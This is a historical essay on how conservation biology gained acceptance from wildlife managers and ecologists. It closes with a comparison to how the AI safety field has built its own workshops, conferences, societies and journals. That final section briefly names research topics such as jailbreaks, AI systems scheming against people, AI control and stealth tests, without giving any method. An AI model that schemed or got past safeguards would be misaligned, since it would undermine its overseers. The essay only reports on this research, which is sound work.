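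By the following summer Teer was warning of "mounting anti-management and anti-hunting forces" around the world. In The Wildlife Society's *The Wildlifer* (1989) he proposed an international wildlife congress for 1992, partly so that countries could defend their policies against them. He described The Wildlife Society as the largest body of professional biologists trained for and working in conservation. That was presumably true, and it implied that conservation was already the society's subject. But only 175 of its members, about 2 percent, lived outside North America, and it spent less than 1 percent of its budget on international work. Many conservation biologists studied the tropics, a part of the subject that wildlife managers had largely left to others.

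### Wildlife managers criticize themselves

Open debate about the two societies' relationship began in 1989 in the *Wildlife Society Bulletin*, The Wildlife Society's journal for practical and professional topics. Thomas Edwards called the two groups "strange but unwilling bedfellows" in the title of an article. An unsigned reply, printed directly after it, argued in its title that wildlife could not afford such bedfellows. Gavin, Bolen and the future textbook author Malcolm Hunter then contributed pieces, bringing the exchange to about fifteen pages.

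Edwards also saw faults in wildlife research. Gawlik cites the article for the view that researchers need a theoretical framework to understand complicated biological interactions. Gavin's title was blunter: "What's wrong with the questions we ask in wildlife research?" These wildlife researchers were criticizing their own profession for having plenty of data but too few general ideas to organize it. The managers' case would lead one to expect that criticism only from outsiders.

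Others thought the profession had paid attention to the wrong animals. According to Gawlik, Wagner wrote in 1989 that people clearly believed wildlife professionals had failed to keep up with what the public wanted. In 1990 R. D. Slack and N. J. Silvy asked whether The Wildlife Society's publications had kept pace with the profession. Gawlik says their evidence suggested that wildlife professionals still concentrated on economically important species, while the public increasingly wanted protection for endangered and nongame animals. Silvy was an insider who had joined the governing council on the same evening that Teer became president.

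Gawlik concluded that the Society for Conservation Biology was filling the gap between what the public expected and what wildlife professionals did. This weakens the claim that the field was nothing new. If wildlife managers had the right ideas in 1933 but were still mostly studying game in the late 1980s, others had reason to start a separate field. The managers could reasonably reply that hunters still funded their work. That dependence explains why the profession was slow to change, but it is also a reason to think the profession would not have changed much on its own.

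Some of its leaders saw the danger. W. Alan Wentz ran for vice president in 1988 and won. In his platform, he wrote that he feared the profession was "losing ground rapidly." It had grown out of hunting, and he thought it now had to make room for people "who have never owned a shotgun."

The profession was also tightening its definition of a wildlife biologist. The Wildlife Society could do this more formally than conservation biologists could because it ran a certification program. By March 1988 it had received 3,530 applications, approved 1,893 people as full Certified Wildlife Biologists and 1,447 as associates, and turned down only 40. Full certification required a suitable education and five years of professional wildlife experience. Late in 1988 the society's council ruled that those years must fall within the previous ten and that work with fish did not count.

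This is ordinary boundary work. The council could exclude most conservation biologists without mentioning them, because a population geneticist at a university was unlikely to have spent five years in a wildlife job. Certification did let employers know what a wildlife biologist had studied, and the Louisville authors thought it also helped give wildlife managers a common body of knowledge, which conservation biologists lacked. They considered conservation biologists' mixed backgrounds a source of both enrichment and conflict.

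Certification could also change the profession. The requirements that took effect in January 1989 included nine semester hours of quantitative science: calculus, basic statistics, and a further course in a subject such as biometry or computer science. A wildlife student with that preparation could follow a model of extinction risk more easily than one who had taken only field courses. Departments that wanted their graduates to qualify had to make room for the mathematics. But in a survey of The Wildlife Society's members reported in 1988, 51 percent opposed making certified biologists prove their qualifications again periodically, and 34 percent were in favor.

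The council therefore made further training voluntary. In 1989 it introduced a program that gave a certificate to biologists who completed 150 hours of professional development in four years. At least 45 of those hours had to come from courses, workshops or meetings directly related to wildlife. A week of training in population viability analysis would presumably have counted, so managers had a small incentive to follow the advice their new president had signed in Louisville.

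### Biological diversity becomes a wildlife issue

The Wildlife Society took up conservation biology's main cause quite early, whatever its members thought of the new field. In 1988 it supported a bill in Congress to establish a national policy on conserving biological diversity. The bill would have required federal agencies to consider effects on diversity when they assessed a project's environmental impact, and would have set up a scientific advisory committee. Salwasser, one of the Louisville authors, chaired the society's conservation affairs committee that year. In 1989 the society also asked Congress to fund national models of biological diversity and of how endangered species recover.

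It is hard to tell how much conservation biologists contributed to this change. They had made "biological diversity" a familiar phrase, and a few people, such as Salwasser and Temple, carried ideas between the two groups. But wildlife managers had been asking for nongame money since the mid-1970s, and federal law already required many of them to look after rare species. Gawlik attributed the change to the public moving closer to Leopold's ethic, which would have pushed wildlife managers in this direction anyway. The new field probably sped up a change that was already under way.

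Membership in the two societies also overlapped. David Capen, who held editorial posts at the *Wildlife Society Bulletin* between 1986 and 1989, listed the Society for Conservation Biology among his affiliations when he ran for The Wildlife Society's council. He presumably saw no contradiction, and joining both required little of a wildlife professor beyond paying the dues. The people who felt most strongly about professional territory may have been a fairly small group who wrote about it.

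Unlike the Society for Conservation Biology, The Wildlife Society had no annual technical meeting of its own. It relied on the North American conference, which another organization ran, and in October 1988 its council decided only to appoint a committee to consider holding its own. Teer's international congress took place a year later than he had hoped. It met in Costa Rica in 1993, and the organizers collected nearly 200 papers for publication, according to The Wildlife Society's *The Wildlifer* (1993). That year the society's president gave an address on the part wildlife management could play in sustainable development.

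Conservation biologists were by then publishing in the managers' journals, as the Louisville authors had recommended. *Combining science and policy in conservation biology* (Meffe and Viederman 1995) argued in the *Wildlife Society Bulletin* that the major advances in conservation would come from politics and economics rather than from laboratories or field sites. Meffe and Viederman thought biologists usually knew enough but that people failed to act on that knowledge.

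Wildlife managers had long made a similar point, that a theory was worth little without someone in an agency to apply it. But if poor implementation was the main problem, some of the blame belonged to the agencies that implemented policy, where most wildlife managers worked. Meffe and Viederman wanted scientists to inform policy in ways that changed how institutions behaved. Teer had asked for almost the same thing in 1988, when he wrote that "science and knowledge are not enough."

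In 1995 The Wildlife Society published *Conservation of biological diversity*, a full report by Ables, Edwards and colleagues that set out the society's position on the role of wildlife management in preserving biological diversity. Its authors included Edwards and Gavin, who had both contributed to the 1989 exchange about the two societies; Harris, who had shown the film about habitat corridors in Louisville; and Ollie Torgerson, who had been vice president under Teer. In 1988, Teer and the other Louisville authors had named biological diversity as conservation biology's central goal and the size of animal populations as wildlife management's.

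## How academic ecologists responded

Wildlife managers thought conservation biologists had too much theory and too little field experience. Academic ecologists didn't object to the theory, but many were wary of the new field because it was applied. Applied work had less prestige in ecology departments than basic research, and it was harder to get grants for. This wariness eased fairly quickly. By 1991 the National Science Foundation was making grants specifically for conservation biology, and the Ecological Society of America had started a journal for applied research.

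### Why ecologists were wary

Meffe recalled in 1997 that many "pure" researchers used to refuse to "dirty their hands with applied problems." In the science news magazine article *Ecology Society Reaches Rare Consensus On Research Agenda*, Pennisi described a tradition in which scientists studied whatever intrigued them and mainly wanted to make intellectual advances. An ecologist who chose to study a species because it was about to disappear, rather than because it was a good test of a theory, went against this tradition.

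Some ecologists felt differently. The Ecological Society of America had formed a section for applied ecology in 1971, and the society's *Applied Ecology Section* calls it one of the society's oldest and most active. The section was meant to connect ecologists with specialists in policy, planning, agriculture and resource management. Soulé and the other founders could therefore have joined an existing group with similar aims, but a section could not offer them jobs or research money.

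Conservation biology had a serious shortage of money, which Stacey and Root described to fellow ornithologists in July 1991 in *A Proposed New Federal Agency for Research on the Environment*. Most funders regarded projects that combined several disciplines as untraditional and risky. A proposal about a specific management problem could fail because reviewers thought its author was "not doing basic science." Agencies such as the Forest Service paid for applied research, but only within their own narrow interests. Much of conservation biology suited neither kind of funder. Stacey and Root were campaigning for a new federal agency, so they had a reason to make the situation sound bleak, but their account fits what others wrote about the low status of applied work.

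Other critics thought the field was not very good. Ann Gibbons reported their complaints in *Science* in 1992, and Curt Meine summarizes them in his chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich. Some dismissed conservation biology as a fad built on fashionable ideas and money that might soon run out. Others thought it was too eclectic, relied too heavily on models, and had too few data and techniques to be useful in practice. Meine does not name the critics, and some of them may have been foresters or wildlife managers rather than ecologists.

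The complaint about easy money came at almost the same time as Stacey and Root's complaint that there was not enough. Both could be right, since private foundations had begun funding conservation by then while federal science grants were still scarce.

The complaint about data was partly fair. In *The Real Work of Systematics*, a 1990 paper addressed to the biologists who name and classify species, Soulé conceded that when a few people first warned about inbreeding in the 1970s, they had hardly any data from rare or captive animals. Zoos and agencies then quickly adopted the geneticists' guidelines but largely ignored the caveats, more or less as a skeptical ecologist would have feared. By 1992, though, the criticism was getting out of date, because *Conservation Biology* was printing more studies of genetics and of particular species, which usually report data.

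In 1992 David Ehrenfeld, still the journal's editor, replied to such critics by defining the field by its goal, "to halt or repair the undeniable, massive damage" to species and ecosystems. He thought many specialists found it "difficult, even hypocritical, to continue business as usual" during this damage. His definition is a good answer to the charge of eclecticism, because people who share a practical goal can reasonably borrow from any discipline that helps, as doctors do, but it does not answer the charge that the field was short of data. It may also have confirmed the suspicions of some ecologists, who were used to judging a colleague's work by what it explained rather than by its purpose.

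### The forum of 1986

Conservation biologists had meanwhile gained some standing from the National Forum on BioDiversity, which the National Academy of Sciences and the Smithsonian Institution held in Washington from September 21 to 24, 1986. The National Academy was harder for ecologists to dismiss than a new society with a few hundred members.

Walter Rosen, a program officer at the academy's National Research Council, conceived the forum and introduced the word "biodiversity" for it. In their foreword to the proceedings, *Biodiversity*, Wilson and Peter (1988) report that the more than 60 people on the program included biologists, economists, philosophers and people from lending agencies. Hundreds of people regularly attended the talks. On the last evening, six of the participants held a satellite teleconference for an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 people at more than 100 sites. Most sites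 were at universities and colleges, where chapters of the scientific honor society Sigma Xi hosted the event. The audience was many times larger than the one at the Society for Conservation Biology's first annual meeting nine months later, so the forum probably introduced the subject to many more academics than the Society could have reached by itself.

The book sold well too. It came out in March 1988, was in its third printing by October, and had gone through fourteen by 1999.

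The forum was more closely tied to the new field than its sponsors' names suggest. Soulé sat on the program committee. Four of the twelve people who organized panels (Soulé, Paul Ehrlich, William Conway and Thomas Lovejoy) had either organized the 1978 conference in San Diego or been announced as speakers there, so the academy was to some extent lending its name to the same circle of people.

It also brought in prominent ecologists from outside that circle. Harold Mooney served on the program committee, and he and Paul Risser wrote chapters for the book. Both later helped write the Ecological Society of America's research agenda.

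The academy paid its share from private money that it could spend on studies it chose, so Rosen presumably never had to persuade a review panel that biodiversity was basic science.

### What the National Science Foundation paid for

Researchers who needed federal grants did have to persuade reviewers, and in the late 1980s the National Science Foundation began asking conservation biologists what it should fund. It sponsored a workshop, which the Society for Conservation Biology ran at Hawk's Cay in Florida. The resulting report was a short book of 97 pages that Soulé and Kohm (1989), in *Research priorities for conservation biology*, edited for the Society. Soulé's 1990 paper lists the five priorities on which the participants agreed:

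1. A crash program of surveys and mapping to find the places that most needed protection, such as those with many species or with species found nowhere else.
2. A small number of permanent research sites in the tropics, perhaps four to eight, where scientists could compare fairly undisturbed ecosystems over many years. The group did not ask for more because there were too few qualified researchers to staff them.
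3. Studies of how people affect ecosystems, including through pollution, introduced species and the breaking up of habitat, with the aim of finding less destructive ways to use land and water.
4. Studies of the physiology, reproduction, behavior, diseases and survival prospects of species, especially those of ecological or economic importance.
5. Training for scientists and resource managers, particularly in developing countries in the tropics.

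Most of this research was recognizably basic biology, done in places where it was urgent, so it made sense to request it from a foundation that paid for basic research. Soulé noted that the foundation might be legally barred from buying land in developing countries, but could pay for research that would help protect that land.

Soulé also had to argue with conservationists who thought there was no time for more research and wanted the money spent on land. He compared buying land without doing research to locking a precious book in a vault, where it would still decay. In one of his examples, from the forests of south Asia, a researcher had found bees nesting up to a kilometer inside a reserve but bringing back pollen only from the plantations outside. If the bees stopped visiting the forest's own trees, the trees might fail to reproduce even if nobody cut them down. A manager could not learn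 this from a map of the reserve, and an ecologist could study it without feeling that the work was beneath them.

In October 1995 the National Science Foundation announced 17 grants, worth about $2 million in total, from a program in conservation biology and restoration ecology, the study of how to repair damaged ecosystems. The foundation's *Researchers Seek Basic Knowledge to Support Conservation and Restoration* (1995) called this the sixth year of awards, so the first were made in about 1990.

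Several of the grants were for practical work. Allison Alberts of the San Diego Zoo was testing whether endangered iguanas bred in captivity survived after release. Eric Mueller was growing corals in the laboratory to see whether they could help restore damaged reefs. Andrew Blaustein of Oregon State University was studying whether ultraviolet light was killing amphibian eggs and whether it made a disease more deadly. The announcement still had "basic knowledge" in its title, so the foundation had evidently widened what it counted as basic research but kept the term.

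The program's 17 grants averaged a little under $120,000 each, and their total was a tiny fraction of federal spending on basic science in universities. Conservation biologists could also apply to the National Science Foundation's other programs. By 1996 its division of environmental biology, which paid for much of American academic ecology, listed conservation biology among its scientific emphases, according to the foundation's *DEB Awards for 1996*. This may have helped more people than the dedicated program did.

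Stacey and Root wrote their complaint when the program was about a year old, so these changes evidently had not satisfied them. They wanted Congress to create National Institutes for the Environment, which would work much like the National Institutes of Health and fund both basic and applied research. Congress had given the National Academy of Sciences $400,000 to study the idea. Many professional societies, including the American Ornithologists' Union, had passed resolutions supporting it, so by 1991 many academic biologists were openly asking for money to do applied work.

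### The Ecological Society of America sets an agenda

In August 1988 the Ecological Society of America began to draw up its own list of research priorities for the 1990s. The preface to the resulting document, *The sustainable biosphere initiative*, calls it unprecedented in scope. It says the society took on the project because scientific academies, government and funding bodies increasingly expected scientists to decide which research mattered most.

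The society presented a draft at its 75th annual meeting, in Snowbird, Utah, in 1990. Pennisi reported that about 2,000 ecologists had agreed on it, although at one time five ecologists could not sit in a room without arguing about what their field was. The society's president, Simon Levin, called the document "quite bold" because it tied the important research problems in ecology to the needs of society.

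"Agreed" was probably too strong. LTER's *The Sustainable Biosphere Initiative*, a notice from a network of long-term ecological research sites, reported that the draft was out for review and that two of the society's committees still had to approve the revised version in October. There is no sign that the 2,000 ecologists voted on it. Still, the society's leaders had presented it to a large meeting of people who had mostly built their careers on curiosity-driven research, apparently without major opposition.

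The final version appeared in the society's journal *Ecology* in 1991, with Jane Lubchenco of Oregon State University as first author. *Iniciativa para una Biosfera Sustentable* (Lubchenco, Olson and colleagues, 1991), the Spanish version, appeared in a Chilean journal the same year. The National Science Foundation paid for the English report and for a workshop on how to follow it up. The grant summary listed the loss of biodiversity, along with climate change and environmental degradation, among the urgent problems that called for better ecology.

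In January 1992 the initiative got an office in Washington, something the society had gone without in the 1970s. The office was meant to apply ecology to public problems. The National Science Foundation provided the main grant, and NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service also contributed, according to Gosz in *Applying ecological science to society's environmental problems*.

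The Ecological Society of America also launched *Ecological Applications* in 1991, to publish research that applied ecology to environmental problems. It had considered another journal much earlier. In a 1976 history that the society quotes on its page about the journal, Robert Burgess wrote that there was clearly a need for one, because *Ecology* was rejecting 70 percent of the papers it received. But a new journal would have to pay for itself almost immediately, and the society was not sure that it could. *Ecological Applications* began as a quarterly, went to six issues a year in 2000 and has published eight a year since 2007.

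*Ecological Applications* made applied research less risky for ecologists' careers. They could now publish it in a journal of their own main society, with other ecologists as referees, without having to call themselves conservation biologists. Hiring committees in ecology departments would know how to judge it. The new journal was a compliment to the Society for Conservation Biology, but it also competed with the society's own journal for papers.

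The Ecological Society of America also became more involved with the Endangered Species Act, which had created much of the demand for biologists' advice. In March 1992 its president set up a committee on the Act's renewal. The committee's assessment, *Strengthening the Use of Science in Achieving the Goals of the Endangered Species Act* (Carroll and colleagues, 1996), appeared in the new journal. By then the society had 7,500 members and listed expert testimony to Congress among its activities. This was not a sharp break with its past, since the 1945 vote against direct action had left the society free to give advice.

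The 1991 agenda's effect on ecologists' everyday behavior is harder to judge. In 1995 the National Science Foundation gave $20,000 for a historical study of how ecologists had used the distinction between basic and applied science. The grant summary called the agenda "pivotal" and made it the end point of that history. But in 1997 Meffe was still complaining that universities rewarded people who brought in large sums for low-risk work.

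### Did the new institutions win acceptance?

The evidence fits a mixture of two explanations for the change. One is that conservation biologists earned it by founding a society and a journal and then showing, paper by paper, that their work was sound. The other is that new laws, funders and students created demand for this kind of research, and ecologists would have taken it up even without the vote in Ann Arbor. Demand probably made ecologists likely to turn to conservation, and the Society and its journal probably made it happen sooner and under the name "conservation biology."

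People close to the field have tended to see the Society and its journal as influential. Meffe thought the field's development was "nearly inevitable and perhaps overdue," but also called the Society and its journal an extraordinarily important catalyst. *A mission-driven discipline* (2006), a history that Meine, Soulé and Reed Noss wrote for the journal, credits the field, the Society and the journal with prompting change in related fields and organizations. Soulé was the Society's first president and Noss had edited the journal, so they were not neutral.

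The timing gives some support to the view that the new institutions mattered. The Endangered Species Act had been in force since 1973, and by 1976 the Ecological Society of America already had an applied section and was considering another journal. But the society didn't begin its agenda until a year after *Conservation Biology* first appeared, and it launched its own applied journal three years after that. If demand from the law had been enough, we might expect ecologists to have acted in the 1970s.

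But demand was also growing in the 1980s, which makes the delay weaker evidence. Wilson wrote in 1988 that interest in biodiversity had been visibly rising since about 1980. He thought this was mainly because scientists had finally collected enough data on deforestation and extinction to see the global problem clearly, and because people were starting to recognize how closely conservation and economic development were connected. He also thought it no coincidence that the Society had formed at about the same time as the forum. In his account, the Society was more a product of the rising interest than its cause.

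Other new fields that crossed the usual academic boundaries to work on environmental problems also did well in the same period. Meine mentions restoration ecology, landscape ecology and ecological economics. Their simultaneous growth suggests that the Society for Conservation Biology was not the main reason ecologists changed their minds. Meffe believed that conservation biology had helped several of these fields develop, but acknowledged that they might have done so without it.

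Research money is the best evidence that the institutions mattered, because the connection is fairly direct. The Society ran a workshop sponsored by the foundation and published the resulting priorities in 1989. The foundation's awards in conservation biology began about a year later. Before 1985 the foundation would have had no organized group of conservation biologists to ask. The Society was soon working with the government in other ways. The National Park Service (1990) credited the Society and the foundation with helping to make possible a workshop report on park research and management, which had a section on viable populations. The National Research Council's *Conserving Biodiversity* (1992), a research agenda for development agencies, cited the Society's priorities alongside those of the Ecological Society of America, which was about seventy years older.

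The foundation paid for the Hawk's Cay workshop, so some of its staff must already have been interested in the subject. It then paid for the ecologists' agenda and their Washington office too. A funder that wanted more research on environmental problems could have worked through the Ecological Society of America alone, though it might have waited longer for a list of priorities, and the list would probably have covered endangered species less.

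The two explanations are hardest to separate for students. Chris Margules, then a young biologist, recalls that scientists took up the new field quickly and that laboratories in biology and ecology departments began to specialize in it. He adds in *A research priority for biodiversity conservation* that a great many other young biologists and ecologists joined in. Departments that wanted good students had a reason to hire people who could supervise them. Some of this interest clearly predated the Society, since American students were already working on hundreds of theses about nongame animals in 1975. Most of those students had to describe themselves as zoologists or wildlife biologists, but by the early 1990s their successors could apply to a program in conservation biology.

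## Conferences, workshops, societies and journals in AI safety

Conservation biology's founders were mostly university biologists asking other biologists to put familiar science to a new use. AI safety began further from machine learning, the discipline it now depends on. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, the online writer guneyulasturker (2025) traces the field to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and credits its members with the first significant efforts to build the field. This account is a little too simple, because security researchers had their own reasons to study how machine learning systems fail. But many early AI safety researchers worked at small nonprofits funded by donations, and they often posted their ideas online instead of submitting them to journals. Others now work for the companies that build advanced AI.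 Both groups can do research without a university department's permission, but they would like machine learning researchers to read it.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. In biology a conference talk earns little credit, but the large machine learning conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, referee full papers and print them in proceedings. Universities count these papers much as they count biologists' journal articles, so an AI safety researcher who wants an academic job has to publish at one of those three or somewhere that universities trust about as much. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI systems do what people intend, think conferences are faster than journals because they have fixed deadlines and can draw reviewers from the people submitting papers. They also think these reviewers are rushed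 and poorly motivated.

### Workshops at machine learning conferences

Workshops are the easiest way into a large conference because they are smaller and less selective than the main program. The call for papers for SafeAI 2025, a workshop at a conference on uncertainty in AI, invited two-page abstracts and full papers of up to eight pages. An abstract could describe unfinished work or work its authors had already published. A committee reviewed the submissions, and at least one author had to attend in person. The workshop had no formal proceedings.

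AI safety often shares workshops with neighboring subjects. SoLaR, a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language models, had invited talks on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), how well language models resist attack, law, and designing AI for different cultures. One accepted paper was about failed attempts to find "jailbreaks" (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) that work on many models at once, and another was about making advanced AI safe in many languages.

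AAAI, a scholarly society for AI researchers, also runs symposia, which last longer than most workshops. In August, *Call for Contributions* (Goel, 2026) advertised the third AAAI symposium on trustworthy AI and risk assessment, planned for November in Arlington, Virginia. Papers were due on September 1 and decisions by September 15, so referees had at most two weeks. The organizers, unlike SafeAI's, planned to publish proceedings.

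Conservation biology's closest equivalent to such a workshop was the session Stanley Temple chaired at the wildlife managers' conference in 1988. Both let newcomers address an established profession at its own meeting, but the hosts could decline to invite them back. A workshop organizer controls the program for a day but not the conference's standards or money.

Workshop papers also earn less credit. The Alignment Journal's founders, who were promoting an alternative, complain that workshops filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and do not give researchers the formal publications they need for their careers. The lack of proceedings is partly deliberate, because it lets an author get comments on an early draft and then send a better version to a main conference. For a graduate student, this can be worth more than a minor publication if the main conference eventually accepts the paper.

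### A conference inside IEEE

Security researchers took a more conventional route. In May 2022, Nicolas Papernot invited papers for the 2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), a new conference meant to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" (Papernot 2022). IEEE is a very large professional society for engineers and computer scientists. Papernot and Patrick McDaniel chaired the first program committee.

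SaTML met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023, then in Toronto and Copenhagen, according to dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*. IEEE scheduled the fourth meeting for March 2026 in Munich. The list of topics has changed little and covers attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them, privacy, fairness, interpretability, and ways to verify that a system has the properties its makers intended. It does not mention AI systems that deceive people or escape their control, although the organizers say the list is not exhaustive, and a paper on deception might fit under several headings.

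Authors get full academic credit. For the 2025 conference, IEEE promised to publish accepted papers immediately in its digital library, free for anyone to read. The first call also let authors post a preprint and warn companies about security flaws while their paper was under review. This is a sensible rule for what Soulé would have called a crisis discipline, because a company may need to fix a flaw before the review is finished.

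SaTML resembles the option that Soulé and his colleagues passed up in 1985, a specialist group inside an existing society. But its organizers have more independence than conservation biologists could have had in a section of the Ecological Society of America. Each computer science conference has its own program committee and proceedings, so SaTML's founders could set their own standards and still use IEEE's name. AI safety researchers have therefore had less reason to start a society just to control refereeing.

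### FAR.AI's alignment workshops

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, California, runs a series of meetings that look more like Soulé's early conferences. The first took place in San Francisco on February 27 and 28, 2023. According to FAR.AI's *Past Events*, researchers from AI companies and universities organized it, and 80 leading machine learning researchers came. Soulé had expected 50 to 70 people at his 1978 conference in San Diego.

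Seven more alignment workshops had followed by July 2026. Five of the eight took place in the same city as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, usually a day or two before the conference. This saves people a second flight, and it probably attracts machine learning researchers who are curious about safety but would not travel far for it. More than 300 researchers went to the December 2025 meeting, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), and more than 200 people attended one in London the following March.

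The London speakers came from a wider range of employers than the speakers the University of California announced in 1978, none of whom worked for a wildlife agency. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists 15 people who gave the opening, keynote or main talks. Four worked at least partly for government bodies, the European Union's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. Three worked for Google DeepMind, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems. Five more DeepMind researchers gave short talks.

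Companies help plan the meetings too. The program committee listed in *San Diego Alignment Workshop* had five members, of whom one worked at OpenAI and another at both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. The equivalent at Ann Arbor would have been timber companies employing a fifth of the main speakers and some of the organizers. There is a good reason to include companies, since they have the newest models and employ many of the people who understand them best. But their employees may find it awkward to argue that a product should not exist, much as members of The Wildlife Society had been reluctant to criticize public agencies.

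The program did include criticism of the field. Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, compared research on whether AI systems scheme against people to the ape language studies of the 1970s, and warned that its methods could be circular. Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals had lost touch with how developers train and use real systems. He wanted theorists to make testable predictions and allow for practical matters such as computing costs. Conservation biologists had received much the same advice about wildlife managers' data in the 1988 Louisville paper.

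FAR.AI invites people to register interest in future workshops but doesn't admit everyone. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer who had entered the field through a fellowship in Cambridge reported that admission to the London meeting was more selective than expected. Selection keeps a meeting small enough for conversation and lets the organizers invite the people they most want to persuade. It also favors those who already have contacts, as Soulé's phone calls did.

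Other meetings are more open. The Technical AI Safety Conference, scheduled for Oxford in May 2026, was free and welcomed people with no research experience, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers*. FAR.AI has also organized narrower meetings, including two on AI control, the study of how to limit the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its operators. AI safety is now large enough to divide into specialties, which conservation biology could hardly have done three years after its first conference.

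FAR.AI posts recordings of its workshop talks online but doesn't publish refereed proceedings. By contrast, the 1978 San Diego conference led to an edited book, which Curt Meine thinks helped define conservation biology.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The closest counterpart to the Society for Conservation Biology is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organization, traces IASEAI's origins to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A steering committee under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began work in May 2024, and the association legally became a nonprofit in November 2024.

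The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on February 6 and 7, 2025, at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD livestreamed the event and listed the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Maria Ressa and Joseph Stiglitz among the speakers. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk or poster, according to *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. CDAC Network reports thousands of participants, most of whom presumably watched online.

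IASEAI's second conference, at UNESCO's building in Paris in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. IASEAI had started with two international organizations as hosts and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, among its guests. About 200 people attended the Society for Conservation Biology's first annual meeting, which Peter Brussard hosted on a university campus in Montana.

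The association also started with much more money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, granted it $1.85 million for general support, according to the institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published about three months after the association's incorporation. The institute recommended another $1.95 million in July 2026, according to its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). The Society for Conservation Biology's entire revenue in 2008, when it was more than twenty years old, was $2.79 million, about 40 percent of it from publications.

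With grants of this size, an association can hold free conferences and hire staff without waiting years for dues and subscriptions to build up, but it depends more on its donors' opinions. A society funded by its journal has to satisfy thousands of readers and libraries, but losing any one of them does little harm. If the Future of Life Institute stopped funding IASEAI, replacing the $1.95 million with dues from 2,000 members would cost each of them almost $1,000.

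CDAC Network puts the membership at more than 2,000, about half of what the Society for Conservation Biology now claims. Both numbers are hard to interpret, because the Society's count has depended on whom it included, and an association with free conferences may have many members who do little more than sign up.

IASEAI entered politics sooner than the Society for Conservation Biology, which took about twenty years to open a policy office. IASEAI presses for enforceable rules on AI as well as technical research, and its council has policy work to do from the start because policy is one of its four official areas.

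The association also takes a broad view of its subject. CDAC Network's director serves on a council committee with Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Mitchell, Luccioni and Rossi are better known for work on AI's ethics and social effects than for research on losing control of it. The refereed papers also cover a wide range of topics. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference has 58 items dated July 15, 2026. One is a test of whether advanced models can act stealthily and recognize their own situation, and another is a proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Others are about AI companies' environmental policies, bias in images and text, and predicting foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario.

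*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends this breadth, arguing that all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field and should be judged on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy that many people have treated as marginal. David Ehrenfeld similarly defined conservation biology by its goal. But a broad field may be harder to referee, because someone who can judge a proof about reinforcement learning may not be able to judge a study of diabetic feet.

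IASEAI publishes its papers through an older society, AAAI. AAAI Press checks the accepted papers and registers the permanent identifiers that let libraries and databases find them. Ehrenfeld's journal had a similar arrangement with Blackwell, though Blackwell was a commercial publisher. Researchers who publish with IASEAI can list a refereed paper that looks familiar to a hiring committee, even one that has never heard of the association.

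### The Alignment Forum and preprints

Much AI safety research appears online before peer review, and some is never submitted for it. The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post technical arguments and results and comment on each other's work. The closest equivalent for conservation biologists in the 1980s was probably a newsletter, like the one the University of Florida mailed to researchers on the Amazon, but readers could not respond to an article the same day.

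Publishing on the forum is fast, and a popular post can get closer scrutiny there than it would from two overworked conference referees. But the Alignment Journal's founders think attention is very uneven and most posts get little expert review. Universities also give researchers no credit for writing useful comments on posts. This matters less at nonprofits and companies, where many of the field's early members worked, so the forum suited them better than it suits a doctoral student who needs a job.

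University researchers rely more on preprints, which are easier to cite. They can post them on servers such as arXiv, but the AI safety field does not run these servers and cannot set their rules. The Society for Conservation Biology, by contrast, could decide how much its journal printed.

### A journal for alignment

Until 2026 AI safety had no well-established journal of its own for technical work on alignment. The Alignment Journal's founders first asked for authors, reviewers and editors in *an alignment journal coming soon*. By September 2026 they had appointed a board and were inviting selected authors to submit papers, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal is at about the stage that *Conservation Biology* had reached in 1986, when Ehrenfeld was its editor but had not yet published an issue.

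The journal grew partly out of a conference, as *Conservation Biology* did. ILIAD, an organization for mathematical research on alignment, held the ODYSSEY conference in 2025 and tried out some of the journal's methods on the proceedings. ILIAD and the journal are both projects of the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence.

The Alignment Journal announced eight senior editors and seven advisers. They come from universities and independent AI safety organizations, and some have worked in both. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the editors, has developed mathematical theories for AI agents and was once an associate of the independent Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Benjamin Van Roy is a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Andrew Saxe studies theoretical neuroscience in London. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated one of the main methods for training chatbots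 on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist on OpenAI's safety team.

Although the field prefers conferences, the founders started a journal so that they could publish papers as they were ready instead of once a year, and recruit referees from neighboring subjects who would never submit to an alignment conference. They also thought that organizing a meeting would distract them from reviewing. They considered alignment a topic that "does not yet have a good home at other conferences." Wanting referees who understand the subject was also one of the strongest reasons for founding *Conservation Biology*.

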